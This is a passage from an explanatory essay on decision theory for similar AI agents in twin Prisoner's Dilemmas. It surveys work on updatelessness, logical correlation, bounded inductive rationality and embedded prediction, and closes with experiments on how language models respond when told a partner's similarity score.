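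Agents might settle on the same method of approximation without communicating if one stood out clearly enough to be what economists call a Schelling point. Kollin accepts this possibility but thinks it helps the evidential version more, since agents who use similar methods are more strongly correlated, whereas intervention requires identical methods. An agent with more computing power would also have to waste some of it to match a weaker partner.

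Kollin's picture of approximation may be wrong. Two AI systems might start from a few basic principles and improve as they learn, rather than starting from an ideal and simplifying it. If their developers choose different principles, the systems may have no common source. Kollin concedes that conditioning might not secure cooperation in that case either, but sees even less reason to expect a logical effect.

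A more ingenious repair has each twin reason as if she were setting the output of ideal UDT. The other twin follows the ideal with probability *a*, so changing the ideal's output from "defect" to "cooperate" would raise his probability of cooperating from 1 − *a* to *a*. Δ is then 2*a* − 1, or 0.8 when *a* is 0.9. Kollin objects that each twin is only pretending to set the ideal's output. If one twin realises that the other is also pretending, and will therefore cooperate, she can gain by defecting. The other can reason the same way, so both defect.

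A reader of Kollin's post questioned the assumption behind all of this, that two slightly different programs must have separate variables. The reader sees the logical variables in an agent's graph as practical tools for predicting what happens when she decides, so she could use a single variable for "what agents like us do in this dilemma". This is the most promising defence, but it gives up much of the contrast with EDT. If she puts two programs under one variable because their outputs usually match, she is using evidence of a correlation to decide where there is logical dependence.

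Kollin takes as a starting point that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, and doesn't claim to have shown that conditioning is correct by some neutral standard. Conditioning also has a drawback, since in Troll Bridge the agent who treats her act as evidence about mathematics refuses to cross.

### Correlations that nobody can check

An agent who conditions on her program's choice needs to know how likely the other program is to cooperate if hers does and if hers doesn't. It is hard to say what would make these probabilities correct. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) calls beliefs about how one computation affects others "problematically subjective".

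Soto imagines two players, Alice and Bob, who have each other's source code but can't predict its output because the programs are equally complex. Alice notices that the two programs are alike, perhaps because the same training method produced them, and concludes that their outputs will probably match. She now has one belief about what Bob's program will do if hers cooperates and another about what it will do if hers defects. She can test only one of these beliefs, because her program has only one output.

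Suppose two observers agree that Bob is 90% likely to cooperate if Alice does. If Alice defects, the first observer thinks Bob is 30% likely to cooperate, while the second thinks Bob is still 90% likely to. For the first observer, Δ is 0.6, so Alice should cooperate, with an expected gain of $599,000. For the second, Δ is 0, so cooperating costs her $1,000. If Alice and Bob both cooperate, the result fits both observers' beliefs equally well.

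Nobody can observe what an untaken act would have caused, either, but researchers can estimate ordinary causal effects by experiment. No comparable experiment is possible here, just as none is possible for MacDermott and colleagues' logical interventions.

According to Soto, beliefs about correlations come from the same rules of thumb that an agent uses to predict ordinary mathematical facts. Agents correct these rules whenever a prediction fails, so agents who learn a lot should come to agree about facts they can check. But their rules could still differ and might give different answers about cases that never arise. For example, Alice might decide against a commitment to cooperate because she expects Bob to react badly, when Bob would have matched it. She never makes the commitment, so she never discovers her mistake. Talking may not help, because each of them still has to judge how the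 other's program would respond to each possible message.

To settle such disagreements, Soto proposes that each agent test its rules on many mathematical questions it can check, and that the agents then rely on whichever rules predict best. The proposal uses logical inductors, which work like markets where simple programs, called traders, bet on mathematical statements. One method combines the bets of the most successful traders from each agent's market. This takes little computation, but a trader may have done well only because its competitors were poor. Putting all the traders in one market from the start, and giving them everything that either agent has observed, is more reliable but takes much more computation.

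This gives agents a reasonable way to choose between rules, but it can't show that the winning rule is right about acts that nobody takes. Soto accepts that the method assumes past success will carry over to new cases. The problem may matter less in practice than in principle. Soto gives a 20% chance that superintelligent AI systems whose sole aim was to coordinate would fail because of it.

### Whether to use what one has learned

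Mathematical knowledge creates another difficulty for updateless agents. In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π, an agent who learns that the digit is odd and acts on that knowledge loses her reason to pay Omega. But knowing the digit might be useful to her in other ways. Soto argues that agents therefore face a trade-off between the benefits of using a fact and the strategic benefits of choosing as if they had never learned it.

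If the agent learns everything first and then lets the facts influence which of them she uses, she has already used them. If she decides without relying on the facts, she is choosing by her prior beliefs, as UDT recommends, and those beliefs may be poor. Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because she can respond to each fact as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but points out that the earlier self had to settle those responses before knowing much. The earlier self can write down an act for each result of a coin toss, but for mathematics she would have to write instructions for a later self who understands far more than she does.

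The trade-off matters most when agents respond to one another. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a crash costs each of them 10, and a driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses 1 while the other gains 1. If one driver expects her opponent to swerve with probability *x* when she commits herself to going straight, then:

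Value of committing = *x* − 10(1 − *x*) = 11*x* − 10

If she waits, she expects him to commit first, forcing her to swerve and lose 1. Committing looks better if *x* is more than 9/11, or about 82%. If both drivers are that confident, both commit, and each loses 10. More thought might have corrected their overconfidence. But if she thinks about her opponent first, she might also learn that he has already committed, which would give her a reason to swerve. She therefore has an incentive to commit before she thinks. Researchers call this a commitment race.

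One reader of Soto's post suggested a compromise in which agents always use the results of their own calculations but remain updateless about what they observe. This would never discourage them from thinking, but they would refuse to pay Omega when the coin is a digit of π. The reader found that acceptable because such cases should be rare. Soto doubts that anyone can sharply distinguish calculation from observation, and worries that other agents might not show the same restraint. The compromise does not disadvantage twins as long as neither can calculate the other's choice before making her own.

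### Learning only from the rewards one receives

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoid asking what rewards untaken options would have brought. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward for that option only. It also considers many hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward.

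The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation, and the total of (reward − promise) over those tests falls without limit.

The agent may therefore reject an attractive hypothesis only if tests have shown that it doesn't keep its promises.

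Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some extremely distant binary digit of π is 1, and nothing otherwise. Standard decision theory assumes that the agent knows all of mathematics, so it recommends calculating the digit. A bounded agent can't do that. If it also can't guess such digits better than chance, the bets it tries will pay 0.5 on average. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 0.7 will overestimate by about 0.2 per test on average, so the agent can reject it. A hypothesis that recommends the sure option and predicts 0.6 will always be correct. The agent must therefore eventually stop estimating its reward at less than 0.6. To avoid overestimating, it must then earn at least 0.6 on average, so it must nearly always take the sure option.

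Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can meet both conditions by running an auction. Hypotheses bid for the right to make each decision. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps bidding more than it earns runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record occasionally gets another chance.

A choice between two options shows how this differs from holding the world fixed. The first option pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and nothing otherwise. Whenever the agent takes the first option, the second would have paid twice as much if the program's output were held fixed. But the second pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first. It learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem for a similar reason. Oesterheld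 and colleagues note that such agents generally choose as EDT recommends in these cases, without having to calculate conditional probabilities.

When two of these agents play a game against each other repeatedly, each eventually averages at least the amount it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the dilemma where mutual cooperation yields 2, that amount is 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for almost any pattern of play that gives both agents more than this, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will settle arbitrarily close to it. Mutual cooperation is one such pattern. Each agent cares only about the current round, so the cooperation doesn't depend on fear of retaliation. It can last if each agent tends to defect in the same rounds in which the other tests defecting. Defecting then yields 1 instead of the 3 that some hypothesis predicted, which gives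 the agent grounds to reject that hypothesis.

The theorem shows that such agents can cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. They could also settle on a pattern in which both cooperate 60% of the time and the first exploits the second the other 40%, which gives them averages of 2.4 and 1.2. Because the theory describes only long-run behaviour, it implies nothing about what a twin should do in a single dilemma with no past tests to learn from.

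### Predicting oneself along with others

In standard theories, a Bayesian agent predicts how the world will respond to its acts but treats its own way of choosing as outside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses are about whole universes that include the agent. It predicts both its own acts and its observations, and its beliefs about the two are linked.

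A simple case shows how the link works. Suppose an agent gives probability *w* to universes in which it and its partner run the same program, and it doesn't yet know whether that program cooperates. In all other universes, the partner's choice is independent of the agent's and equally likely to go either way. Then:

Probability that the partner cooperates, if the agent cooperates = *w* + (1 − *w*)/2

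Probability that the partner cooperates, if the agent defects = (1 − *w*)/2

The difference Δ is therefore *w*, the agent's probability that the two run the same program. The full theory also covers partial likeness, which Meulemans and colleagues call functional similarity. Two agents might be alike because they came from the same AI model, share genes, or independently found the same solution to a problem.

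The agent expects some likeness even before it has any evidence, because it starts by giving higher probability to simpler universes, meaning those that a shorter program can describe. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent and 10 more to specify "and another the same", a universe with two copies takes 1,010 bits. A universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. Each extra bit halves the starting probability, so the universe with copies is about 2⁹⁹⁰ times as probable as any particular universe with an unrelated partner. But there are so many possible unrelated partners that a copy may still be unlikely overall. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's acts always carry some information about its surroundings. The amount could be very small, however, and whether it is enough for cooperation depends on the stakes.

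Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions will become accurate. Agents who meet this condition settle into what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with everyone else's. Soto's worry applies here too, because the predictions become accurate about what actually happens but can still be wrong about acts the agent never takes.

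Meulemans and colleagues conclude that it is rational for agents who are part of the world to reason as EDT recommends. Their theory explains well how a correlation between similar agents could arise even if the agents can't see each other's code and aren't exact copies. But a causal theorist can make all the same predictions about a similar partner and still hold those predictions fixed when comparing acts. The agents in the theory cooperate because they choose by conditioning on their own acts, and a theory of prediction can't by itself show that they should choose this way.

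### Telling language models how similar they are

In August 2026, researchers tested what AI language models do when they are told that a partner reasons like them. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) had already provided some theory. It studies a game in which each player chooses a policy and then receives a number that measures how different the two policies are. A policy might be to cooperate only when the difference is small. Switching to a policy of always defecting changes the number and may therefore cause the other player to defect, so even a causal theorist can have a reason to choose a cooperative policy.

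That reason is absent from the main experiment in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), where the similarity between the agents is fixed before the model chooses. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points in a single Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They also told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%, and that the other agent could see this figure too. They collected ten responses from each of nine models at every similarity level.

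| Model | When the prompt didn't mention similarity | As the similarity score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defected almost every time | Always defected at 0%, and began to cooperate every time somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defected almost every time | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but never at 100% |
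| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected almost every time | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two acts | Mixed the two acts, cooperating slightly more |

The middle column agrees with the earlier finding by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas of this kind. Compared with that baseline, the score has a very large effect on six of the nine models.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. Many treated a score of 60% as a 60% chance that the partner would do whatever they did, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. Δ is then 0.6. Cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 1, so they cooperated. The threshold for cooperating is then a score of 50%. A few models assumed that a partner who didn't match them would do the opposite. Δ is then only 0.2, defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and the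 threshold rises to 75%.

By contrast, GPT 5.4 mini, and Claude Haiku at the highest scores, reasoned that defecting is better whatever the partner does, that a similar partner will see this too, and that both will therefore defect. They used the score to predict what the partner would do but didn't treat that prediction as depending on their own choice. A causal theorist would use the score in the same way.

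Kundu and colleagues ran variations of the experiment on five of the models. When they raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and the payoff for cheating a cooperator from 3 to 6, the threshold on the first reading fell to 20%. In line with this, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate nearly every time at scores between 10% and 30%. The prompt's wording also affected the models' choices. When it gave the percentage by which the agents differed, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected.

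The other four games were Chicken, a three-player public goods game, the Traveller's Dilemma (in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other) and the Stag Hunt (in which hunting together pays best but a player risks hunting alone). Cooperation was hardest to achieve in the public goods game. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates, once the score reached 60%, while DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time. Kundu and colleagues note that with a 50% chance of matching each partner, both partners join in only 25% of the time. But each extra contribution is worth the same amount, so the threshold for a model that maximises its expected payoff is still 50%. The calculation that seems to explain the models' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore doesn't explain their caution in this game.

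### Where the similarity score came from

In the main experiment, the similarity score was just a number in the prompt. Kundu and colleagues also measured similarity by giving five models 150 questions from each of four tests, which covered personality, moral choices, problems like Newcomb's and expert academic knowledge. They scored each pair of models both by comparing their answers, usually by counting how often they agreed, and by having each model read the other's answers and explanations and judge how similar the other was to itself.

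Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was agreement on the academic questions, which was much lower. The models then played the dilemma after seeing their scores:

| Test | Average payoff, scored by comparing answers | Average payoff, scored by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Problems like Newcomb's | 1.43 | 1.55 |
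| Academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

Mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2, so the models gained up to about 73% of the extra payoff available from cooperation. But the bottom row shows that the same models cooperated often or hardly at all depending on who calculated the score. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), models infer how similar they are from a history of interactions instead of receiving a score.

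A further test makes it doubtful that the models were responding to evidence about their partners. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone reasons. Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the score as noise, but at 100% they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Three models also cooperated in some runs of the main experiment when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but described it as unavailable.

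The experiments show that many models defect by default and that a claim of similarity can make them cooperate. The models usually explained cooperating as a way to get more points for themselves, and rarely appealed to the total payoff of both players. Kundu and colleagues chose the models partly for their cost and warn that later models may examine the source of a score more carefully.

None of this can show which decision theory is right. A model that cooperates at high scores may be treating its choice as evidence of the other agent's choice, or it may be assuming that one computation produces both. Both theories give the same Δ here if the score is the probability that shared reasoning makes the choices match. The model may also have learned the argument for cooperation from its training data without applying it well, as the results with random scores suggest. Kundu and colleagues cite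 tests by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to EDT, but those tests are evidence only of the models' opinions.

The higher payoffs don't settle the matter either. Pairs that cooperated got 2 points each and pairs that defected got 1, much as one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. A causal theorist would instead compare a cooperating model's payoff with the payoff it would have got by defecting against the same partner, which is always one point higher.
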